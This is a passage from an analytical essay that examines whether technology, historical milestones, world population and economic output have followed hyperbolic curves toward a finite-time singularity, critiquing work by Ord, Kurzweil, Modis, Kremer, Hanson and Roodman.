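So what if the generation time does shrink? Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive loops take, and let the gains be the amounts that each loop adds to A. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

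1. The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time.
2. The gains add up to infinity, so that A grows without any bound.

Without the first condition, only finitely many loops finish by any given date, and finitely many finite gains have a finite total. The second condition rules out gains that shrink too quickly. If the gains were 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, even infinitely many loops would raise A by only 2. When both conditions hold, all the loops finish by the finite date, and A passes every finite level by then.

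Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. Ord gives the example of a system that multiplies A by 2^A on every loop, while the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on. A never reaches infinity in finite time, because the loop times add up to infinity. Yet gains of just 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would be enough if the loop times shrank slightly faster.

The second system also shows that a mathematical infinity may mean little in practice. Suppose the first loop takes six months, each later loop takes half as long as the one before, and the gains in A are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Infinitely many loops then fit into a year, and A becomes infinite by the end of it. But after 30 loops A has risen by only about 4, and all the remaining loops must fit into 0.03 seconds, so the model becomes physically absurd before anything of practical importance has happened.

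### From human speed to machine speed

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI research contains feedback loops of very different lengths. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades, improving the way a model is trained takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds. But the shortest loops involve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if everything else stays the same. This is his judgement about engineering, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

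If the generation time has a floor and each loop improves A by a fixed percentage, Ord expects growth to go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, the generation time falls, and the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, now at machine speed.
4. Improvements run out, and A levels off on a plateau.

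Suppose each loop improves A by 20%. If a loop takes a year, A grows by 20% a year. If automation gradually cuts the loop to a month, A ends up growing about ninefold a year. While the loop is getting shorter, a logarithmic graph of A bends upwards, as step 3 of the accelerating-change argument requires. The graph then becomes straight again, because the loop can be shortened this way only once.

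Ord assumes that each loop adds a fixed percentage, which he finds plausible, but other patterns would change the phases. If each loop added a fixed amount, growth would be linear once the generation time reached its floor. If the percentage kept rising from loop to loop, growth would stay faster than exponential even then, although it still could not reach infinity in finite time.

Ord doesn't think this makes the acceleration harmless. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, people would face a decade of progress every year.

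### Reading a rising growth rate

An upward bend on a logarithmic graph can be a sign of an approaching finite-time singularity, as Kendiukhov suggests, but double exponential growth and the temporary second phase of Ord's sequence produce the same bend.

More data can't settle whether the blow-up condition holds, because the condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity and nobody can observe more than a finite range. Feedback that looks too weak today might strengthen later, and feedback that looks strong enough might equally weaken. Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against, but he thinks people should also look at how p is changing and how far the generation time could fall.

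A rising growth rate may not come from feedback. Burtsev points out that extra money, computers or staff can produce fast progress in a system whose improvements don't amplify one another. A system that has just begun to amplify its own improvements may grow so slowly at first that nobody can tell it from one that doesn't. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how much each gain in research ability adds to the next and compare that with how much harder further progress becomes.

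Li and colleagues calculated how long detection takes under ideal conditions, where the observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. For p = 1.39 and improvements of 1% each, their formula implies that this observer needs about 130 improvements to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5% chance of error. By then A has risen about 3.6-fold, and roughly 60% of the expected time to infinity remains. A real observer has to estimate these quantities from noisy data and would take longer. Larger improvements make acceleration easier to detect, but less of the time to infinity remains once it is detected.

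The date of the runaway would remain uncertain even if p were known to be above 1. In the same model, with p known to be 1.39 and each improvement doubling A, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current average wait for a doubling, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. The range doesn't narrow in relative terms as the runaway approaches. If p is known only to be above 1 and could be just above it, the expected time left is infinite even though the runaway is certain, because the smallest values of p put the date so far off.

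### A model that has to fail

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something has to stop the growth before t*, such as a minimum generation time or a physical limit on computing. In Ord's view, a hyperbola can still be a good model of the earlier growth, just as an exponential is a good model of bacteria in a fresh dish even though the dish will fill up.

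The hyperbola's accuracy depends on where the growth stops. In the example with p = 2, A reaches 1,000 about 18 days before the end of year 50. If the hyperbola holds until then and fails immediately afterwards, it will still have predicted a thousandfold rise, where an exponential with the same starting rate predicted less than a threefold one. But if a ceiling holds A to 3, the hyperbola goes wrong soon after year 33, and the exponential is closer to the truth in year 50.

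Kendiukhov also defends such models by arguing that an infinity can mark roughly when one kind of growth must give way to another. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". We can't tell from the formula what the new regime will be. The variable A would stay finite if it grew exponentially at machine speed, levelled off or collapsed, and any of these changes could begin well before the date the formula gives.

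## Do history's great milestones come faster and faster?

Milestones come faster and faster on the lists that supporters of the accelerating-change argument cite. But the usual way of choosing events for these lists makes milestones appear to speed up whether or not they really did.

The best-known example is a chart that Kurzweil called "Countdown to Singularity", in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It covers turning points from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis gives the time from each event to the present, and the vertical axis gives the time from that event to the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. Here are some of the entries behind one version of the chart, from the list in Korotayev (2018), *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*:

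| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of the time left until 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 46% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |

When both axes are logarithmic, a line with a slope of one means the two quantities are proportional, so an event ten times closer to the present is followed by a gap ten times shorter. A flat line would mean a steady pace. If every gap uses up about half of the remaining time, infinitely many milestones fit in before the time runs out, which is Ord's Zeno condition again. Taken literally, the chart implies that the pace becomes infinite in the year its maker counts back from, in this case 2000.

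Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, and Korotayev objects that it is hyperbolic. Both descriptions have a basis, because the gaps between milestones shrink by a roughly constant factor each time. The pace therefore rises exponentially with the number of milestones. It rises hyperbolically with calendar time, along a curve that has a singularity, a finite date at which the pace would become infinite.

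### Twenty-eight milestones from 302 dates

The dates in the table come from Modis, the physicist who disputed Kurzweil's "knee". His first list, of 20 milestones, came from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics said the choice could be biased. So for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) he combined 13 lists. They included timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer, and one of Modis's own. He added his own partly because the others neglected the twentieth century.

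The lists held 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time intervals that get longer the further back they go, and took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

To measure how much change each milestone brought, he defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, which makes the change equal to a constant divided by the gap. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore counts as twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap, regardless of what either milestone did. Rising "change" by this measure means only that the gaps are shrinking.

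Modis fitted two curves to these values, numbering the milestones in order instead of using their dates. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, for ever. The other is a bell curve, which rises in the same way at first, peaks around 1990 and then falls, so the total amount of change follows an S-curve. Modis reports a confidence level of 70% for the bell and 30% for the exponential. These are the chances of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the curve were correct, and neither is low enough to rule out its curve. Part of the bell's advantage comes from the last gap, the 45 years from the cluster containing DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy to the cluster containing the internet. The previous gap was 50 years, and on the exponential curve the last one would have been about half as long.

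Modis preferred the bell curve, partly because he found the exponential forecast absurd. It predicted gaps between milestones of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 years and so on, which add up to about 25 years, so every future milestone would arrive before 2026. On the bell curve, the next milestone would come in the 2030s, with longer gaps after that. Twenty years later, in an update also titled *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that the exponential forecast had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none.

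The bell curve has not been especially accurate either. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a new list of 14 milestones, from fire to AI, and dates AI to 2023, ten years before the bell curve's forecast of about 2033. Modis fits another bell curve to this list and expects the next milestone around 2050, with less change than AI brings. But the last three gaps on the list are 46, 46 and 28 years, so they are not getting longer. The new curve peaks just after the last data point, so the decline comes from the type of curve Modis chose and does not yet appear in his data.

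### Two lists and one equation

At almost the same time as Modis's first study, the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov drew up a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He found that each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and that the phases converged on 2004.

Korotayev re-analysed both lists. He turned each gap into a rate, in milestones per year, and let a least-squares fit find the year in which the rate becomes infinite. With t as the calendar year, the results are:

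- Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003, with an R² of 0.9989
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with an R² of 0.9991

R² is the share of the variation a curve accounts for, so both fits look almost perfect. The exponents are so close to one that Korotayev drops them. The first formula then gives about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29 and about one per century around 1829.

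The formula also predicts later milestones. Applied one gap at a time from the internet in 1995, it puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. A supporter could probably find a candidate for each date, while Modis counts only AI, and the method has no rule for deciding who is right.

The R² is also less impressive than it looks, because the rates span about eight orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, a curve that missed every gap by a factor of two would still have an R² of about 0.98.

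The date is much less certain than the curve. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted the same two lists by another method and got different years:

| List | Fitted by | Year of infinite pace |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis (exponential curve) | about 2022 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058, give or take 18 years |
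| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016, give or take 3 years |

The 2058 figure should be 2038, because Bellina and colleagues count Modis's dates back from 2020, but he counted from 2000. Even with this correction, the dates for each list differ by more than a decade, and three of the six have already passed.

The estimated date of the endpoint depends on the last few milestones. Moving it from 2000 to 2029 lengthens the gap back to the Industrial Revolution by 13%, to the invention of agriculture by 0.3%, and to the first mammals by practically nothing. A good fit over billions of years is therefore almost no evidence for a particular date.

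Korotayev doesn't expect a runaway. He thinks the date marks roughly when the old pattern must end, and that the slowdown began some decades ago, as it did in world population growth.

### A straight line from a steady history

Suppose that something equally notable has happened every ten years for the last ten million years. The pace never changes. A historian who wants a short list covering the whole period picks one event from each factor of ten:

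| Years ago | Years to the next event on the list |
|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 10 | |

The gap between each event and the next is 90% of the time that was left until the present. On Kurzweil's axes, these events form a perfectly straight line with a slope of one, entirely because of how the historian chose them.

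The points stay close to the line even if the events are chosen less neatly. If the historian replaces the event of 1,000 years ago with one of 3,000 years ago, two of the gaps become 7,000 and 2,900 years, but the points barely leave the line because each step on the axis is a factor of ten. The two axes are also related, since the gap between two past events can't be longer than the time since the earlier one. No point can therefore lie above the line where the two are equal, and a point falls far below it only if the list includes two events that are very close together relative to their age.

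Modis's procedure comes close to the historian's. His buckets lengthen logarithmically into the past, and he sized each one to catch a single cluster of dates. Having one milestone per bucket spreads the milestones fairly evenly over the logarithm of time. He chose the buckets after looking at the dates. The clusters may be real, but the method favours a straight line.

One of Modis's sources shows how much the format of a list can affect the spacing of its milestones. Sagan's Cosmic Calendar compresses the history of the universe into a single year, so that a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475. Modis noticed that in places Sagan seemed to be filling one calendar slot after another. When he converted the entries into years, fifteen in a row, from the first worms to the first hominids, were about 41 million years apart, one for each day. The last eleven were about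 475 years apart, one for each second. The list doesn't accelerate within either stretch, only between them, where Sagan switches to shorter units of time.

### Memory, and Charlemagne's forecast

People also remember recent events in finer detail, which could make milestones seem to come faster. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) presented a series of notable events in which the gaps seemed to shrink to zero within a few decades, but asked whether this impression was "just a by-product of the way humans allocate memory space to past events". In an update, Schmidhuber (2012) described the series as covering more than 40,000 years, or 512 lifetimes, and left the question open.

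Modis has the same doubt. An acquaintance told him he should have listed Facebook, which she thought was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. Modis wrote that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern of his milestones. In that case, observers in every period would think the end was close.

One way to test a predicted singularity date is to work out what earlier observers would have predicted. Bellina and colleagues repeat an example from a 1960 article on world population by the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. With data up to the year 800, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity about 300 years ahead. Napoleon, with data up to his own time, would have predicted one about 30 years ahead. If population had always followed a single hyperbola, both men would have predicted the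 same date.

The test can be repeated with milestones. If a scholar at Charlemagne's court had Modis's list up to his own time, it would end with the invention of zero and the fall of Rome, which Modis dates to about 560. The last three gaps between milestones would be 6,093, 2,470 and 997 years, each about 40% of the one before. A scholar who continued the pattern would expect the next milestone in about 963 and infinitely many by 1236. The next milestone on Modis's list is the Renaissance, in 1461. A real scholar of the time would also have listed recent events that we have forgotten, which would probably have made the predicted runaway point even earlier.

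### How strong is the defence?

Korotayev also had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events. He began to take their lists seriously when he found that nearly the same equation fitted both. Modis and Panov had worked independently and shared no sources. The origin of life is the only milestone with roughly the same name and date on both lists, and the lists hardly match for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago.

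This rules out copying but not a shared habit of selection. Two people who choose largely different events may still get the same curve because they space their choices in a similar way. Any list spread evenly over the logarithm of time will give an exponent of one. The constants, 2.054 and 1.886, were also unlikely to differ much. If each event on a list is r times closer to the endpoint than the one before, the constant is r/(r − 1), which lies between 1 and 2 for every r above 2. The dates were likely to be close too, since two people working just after 2000 would naturally end their lists near the same year. Korotayev himself attributes much of that agreement to coincidence.

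The other defence is that evidence for the early milestones comes from rocks, fossils and DNA, so fading memory can't explain why they are so far apart. This is a good but partial answer to Schmidhuber's objection, because people living today still decide which fossils count as milestones. Every entry on Modis's list from the first primates to the first stone tools concerns the branch of life that leads to us. Boyer, a biochemist, covered the early earth in much finer detail. His list has 13 entries between 4.8 and 2.1 billion years ago, including the nitrogen atmosphere and the first use of oxygen by living things. It then has only two before the first humans 2.6 million years ago, so his milestones become rarer for most of the earth's history.

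Modis also found that the major events in the history of life came at a fairly constant rate for almost 800 million years, from the end of what he calls the geological phase until about 20 million years ago. The supposedly universal acceleration therefore paused during this part of the record, where human memory plays no role.

Bellina and colleagues propose a mechanism that would produce a real acceleration. They suppose that new milestones arise from combinations of old ones. The number of possible combinations roughly doubles with each new milestone, but larger combinations are less likely to succeed. If each extra element multiplies the chance of success by α, each new milestone multiplies the pace by 1 + α, and the pace rises hyperbolically. They estimate α at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's. This mechanism could explain step 2 of the accelerating-change argument, but they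 obtain α by fitting the same lists. A list with the same spacing would give the same α even if its compiler had picked the events from a steady history.

Even so, change has probably been faster in recent centuries than it was in the Stone Age. It would be hard to find changes in human life between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago that match those of the last two centuries, however closely anyone looked. But to show that the pace of change follows a hyperbola with an end date, researchers need something they can count without first deciding which events matter, such as the number of people alive.

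## Did population and output grow along a curve that runs to infinity?

World population grew roughly along such a curve, a hyperbola, for several centuries up to the 1960s, and then stopped. Whether it had followed the same curve since the Stone Age is much less certain, because the early figures are so poor. Growth in world output also sped up over the long run, but since 1990 output has grown more slowly than a hyperbola would require.

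### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* that gave a date for infinite population. They had gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. Because the exponent is close to 1, population is almost inversely proportional to the time left until late 2026, and it doubles each time about half of the remaining time passes. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The formula divides by zero on 13 November 2026, while the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

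| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

Von Foerster and his colleagues chose this kind of curve because they thought that people, by communicating, can form a coalition that works better against nature the more members it has. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as the bottle fills, and their numbers follow an S-curve. For people, the researchers let the growth rate rise with population, and their data gave a rate almost exactly proportional to it. This corresponds to p = 2 in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with A standing for population instead of technology.

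David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the article's choice of a Friday the 13th as a joke, but the article had a serious aim. Its authors expected food technology to keep up with population, so that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving, and they wanted societies to cut the birth rate by about half.

They also extended the formula backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is close to some independent guesses, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

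Bellina and colleagues took their Charlemagne example from this article. Its figures of 300 years for Charlemagne and 30 for Napoleon are margins of error in predicting the 2026 date, not the time each man would have thought was left. If the claim is right, predictions made in different centuries would have converged on a single date, as they should if population followed one hyperbola. But the article doesn't print the calculations and describes them only as simple.

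### Where the curve broke

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. The main cause was a fall in births. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), cites United Nations figures showing that the average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Falling death rates speed up population growth at first, and falling birth rates later slow it down. Economists have several explanations for why births fall as incomes rise. One is that when wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, especially as women's earnings rise. Another is that when work demands more skill, parents tend to have fewer children and spend more on educating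 each one.

The break was easy to miss in the population total. In 1987, nineteen years after the growth rate peaked, Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Very fast growth in the 1950s and 1960s had built up a lead that took decades to disappear. The break showed much earlier in the growth rate, whose 1970s average was already slightly below the formula's.

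The formula would have failed soon even if birth rates had stayed high. It requires population to double in the 20 years after 1987 and again in the ten years after 2007. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility. Children take many years to grow up and have children of their own, so this feedback loop has a minimum generation time. In Ord's analysis, such a minimum rules out a finite-time singularity.

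### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, replaced the engineers' coalition with a specific mechanism. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The simplest version of his model goes as follows:

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology, A, is therefore proportional to population: it equals gN, where g measures how inventive each person is.
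2. The amount of land is fixed, so if technology stays the same, extra people reduce income per person. Following the economist Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that population rises whenever income is above a certain level and falls whenever it is below. Better technology then leads to more people, and nobody ends up richer. If land's share of output is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
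3. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population. With the same land share it equals 3gN, so growth is hyperbolic with p = 2.

To test this, Kremer compiled population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Here are some of them, with the average growth rate until the next date in his series. The last column shows that rate per billion people, which would be the same in every row if the model were exactly right.

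| Year | Population | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 million | 0.0004% | 0.4% |
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% | 9.9% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

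The last column hardly changes from 1500 to 1960, although population rose sevenfold. Across the whole series, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and this relationship accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If it had continued to hold after 1960, population would have become infinite in about 2023.

The 92% is weak evidence about ancient times, however, because it depends on differences in percentage points, and an error of 0.07 points is tiny beside a modern growth rate of 2%. Around 4000 BC, population was growing about 19 times as fast as the relationship implies. Kremer found some evidence of a break around 200 BC and suggested that settling new land might have raised growth before then.

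Better technology would not have produced this acceleration without more people. Kremer considered an alternative in which technology speeds up its own growth regardless of population. To match the population record, the exponent on this feedback would have to be about 4. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, so by the 1990s it should have been growing eight times as fast, but it was not. Kremer concluded that the exponent can't be above 1, and one calibration to modern growth rates gave him 0.4. With a fixed number of people, an exponent of 0.4 means that technology's growth rate falls over time, so the runaway in his model comes from population growing in response to better technology.

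That response also explains how the runaway ends. Population can't adjust to better technology instantly, and it falls further behind as inventions come faster, so income per person rises. Once people are rich enough to want fewer children, population growth slows. Kremer's fuller model has a long acceleration followed by a demographic transition, without famine or environmental collapse. He built the model after the transition had begun, so it didn't forecast the break.

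### Five regions cut off by the sea

The world has only one history, so Kremer looked for separate populations to compare. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Larger regions could feed more people and so, if Kremer was right, should have developed faster. By about 1500, when European voyages were ending the isolation, the regions looked like this:

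| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering but had boomerangs and polished stone tools, which Tasmanians lacked. The Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, there would be a one in 24 chance of the four regions that still had people falling into this order.

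This is good evidence that isolated small populations develop more slowly, and it doesn't depend on growth rates in the distant past. But a large region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more climates to try them in, so its advantage may not come only from having more inventors. The regional comparison also doesn't show that growth follows a hyperbola. When Kremer set his formula to match the population density of the Old World, it gave the Americas only about a sixth of their actual density. The formula also needed a link between population and growth more than six times as strong as the one in his world data. He attributed part of the gap to poor estimates and to contacts between regions, and acknowledged that the simple equations might also contribute to it.

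### From people to output

Population stops being a good measure of what an economy can do once better technology makes people richer instead of more numerous, so later researchers turned to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that up to 1973 output rose roughly with the square of population, because people became richer as well as more numerous. If population follows a hyperbola with p = 2, output proportional to its square follows one with p = 1.5 and reaches infinity on the same date.

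Researchers disagree about the shape of the output curve. The economist Robin Hanson divides it into a few long stretches of steady exponential growth. Roodman fits a single accelerating process with random shocks. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the early data are too poor to tell a hyperbola from a few separate jumps.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, describes growth since two million BC with three "modes". Each has its own constant growth rate, and the faster one gradually takes over from the slower:

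| Mode | Doubling time of output | Becomes the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A faster growth mode can exist inside a slower economy for a long time without noticeably affecting total growth. Hanson suggests scientific activity as a possible example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

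In each of the last two growth modes, output grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as in the one before. If another such jump occurred, output would double every one to three weeks. No single mode in this model takes output to infinity in a finite time, but an endless series of such jumps would, because each mode would be shorter than the last.

The forecast depends heavily on the method used. Hanson also tried a simple sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well and includes a stage between farming and industry with a 58-year doubling time. If that stage counts as a mode, some of the past jumps are much smaller, and the next doubling time could be as long as four years. Hanson's methods give dates for the next mode that range from 1963 to 2162, and three of those dates had passed by 2000.

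He tested the method on data that stopped in 1900. The sum of four exponentials implied that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred three-mode version implied a 22-fold rise. It has done less well since. It implies growth of about 5.5% a year by 2020, as industry overtakes farming, but by Roodman's figures output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

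Hanson's exponential models missed the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The closer fit isn't decisive, because the exponential models have more adjustable parameters and the ancient data have errors far larger than 2%.

### Random shocks and a median date

Roodman wanted to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects last because a larger economy goes on to grow faster. He used the mathematics that financial economists use for share prices. In his model, the growth rate of output Y in each instant is

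growth rate = sY^B + δ + a random shock

where s is a constant, B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and δ allows for a steady loss or gain. If B were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data between 10,000 BC and 2019, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That makes p about 1.55.

In the fitted model, starting from output in 2019, output is practically certain to reach infinity, though he had hoped that randomness would make this merely possible. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data move the median to as early as 2041 or as late as 2060.

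Chance matters more when the simulations begin in 10,000 BC. Of twenty simulated histories that Roodman plotted, one takes off before 3000 BC, and others still haven't by AD 5000. When he fitted the model to data going back a million years and started the simulations there, 98% of them never took off. He suggests that either our ancestors were very lucky or the model leaves out something important, such as the way income and population keep each other in balance.

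Roodman also checked whether each observation would have surprised someone who had fitted the model to all the earlier ones. If the model were right, the observations should be spread evenly across the range of its predictions, from low to high. But output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past. All four observations since 1990 were low in that range.

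Growth has fallen further behind the curve since then. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives an even chance that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2043. On a smooth hyperbola with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have grown by about 8% in 2025. NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* puts that year's growth at 2.7%.

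Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He reads the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, a simulated boom turned into a crash.

He also gives a theoretical reason to take acceleration seriously. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people reinvest enough over a generation to double all four, output doubles because there are twice as many workers, machines and skills, and doubles again because better technology gets twice as much from each. Output is now 4, so the next generation can reinvest four times as much. That takes every input from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

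Standard economic models avoid this by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates that don't depend on output. Roodman finds that assumption hard to justify over thousands of years. But his example also assumes that a richer economy produces more workers. That was a reasonable description of most of history, but the demographic transition broke that link.

### How much can ancient numbers show?

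Few independent measurements of world output exist from before modern times, which bears on Garfinkel's criticism. Roodman calculated output in 10,000 BC by multiplying an estimated population of four million by $400 a year per person, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Most of his ancient output series therefore consists of population estimates converted into dollars.

DeLong (1998), whose output series Hanson used, estimated early incomes from the speed of population growth, using a relationship between the two that held from the early nineteenth century until roughly the Second World War. He estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

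Population estimates are better, since some rest on Roman and Chinese censuses, but they also become guesses further back in time. Published estimates often agree closely, partly because their compilers copied or adjusted earlier ones. Roodman uses error margins of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. He also found an apparent arithmetic error in a prehistoric estimate that Hanson relied on. The source gives half a million people as the product of an area and a population density, but the correct product is 9.65 million.

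The period from 4000 BC to AD 1000 shows how much depends on these guesses. In Kremer's main series, population rises from 7 million to 265 million, with an average doubling time of about 950 years. This is close to the doubling time of Hanson's farming mode because both took most of their figures for this period from the same atlas of population history. Growth averaged 0.08% a year before AD 1 and 0.04% in the thousand years after, although there were far more people by then. On a hyperbola with p = 2, the growth rate should have risen many times over. These figures look much more like one exponential stretch than part of a hyperbola.

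Kremer also reprints a series by the ecologist Edward Deevey, which has 86.5 million people alive in 4000 BC, twelve times as many. By those figures, population rose sharply after the invention of farming and then grew by only 0.01% a year until AD 1. This pattern fits neither the hyperbola nor Hanson's 909-year doubling time.

Kremer's partial answer is that random errors should make the relationship between population and growth harder to find, because underestimating the population at one date makes the growth after it look too fast. He also found a positive relationship in all three of the other data sets he tried. These results support the general claim that growth was faster when there were more people, but a few separate jumps would produce the same relationship. Garfinkel's criticism seems right about the shape of the curve. Growth was far slower in 10,000 BC than in 1900, but the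 data can't show whether it rose smoothly in between.

### Could machines replace the missing people?

Scott Alexander's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) treats the slowdown in population growth as the end of an actual runaway. For most of history, technology led to more people, and more people led to more technology. When population growth slowed, half of that loop stopped working. Industrial machinery made up for some of the missing people, but it did not turn wealth into new researchers as births once had. Alexander suggests that AI might do this, because money could then buy researchers directly.

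The idea fits Kremer's model well, with one qualification. The model requires better technology to lead to more inventors, but those inventors could be machines instead of people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes a similar point about models like the one Charles Jones published in 1995, which need a growing population just to keep growth exponential. In such models, it is no surprise that growth hasn't sped up since 1880. But if more output again led to more "people", growth could again be faster than exponential.

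AI Impacts likewise notes that the biological limits on population growth might not apply if machines could substitute for human labour. Copying a computer program doesn't take the twenty years that a person needs to grow up. However, the machines would have to replace people in enough of the work. A calculator or a loom makes each worker more productive, but people must still supply the rest of the labour, and their number no longer rises with output.

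## Does the history of computing show growth without end?

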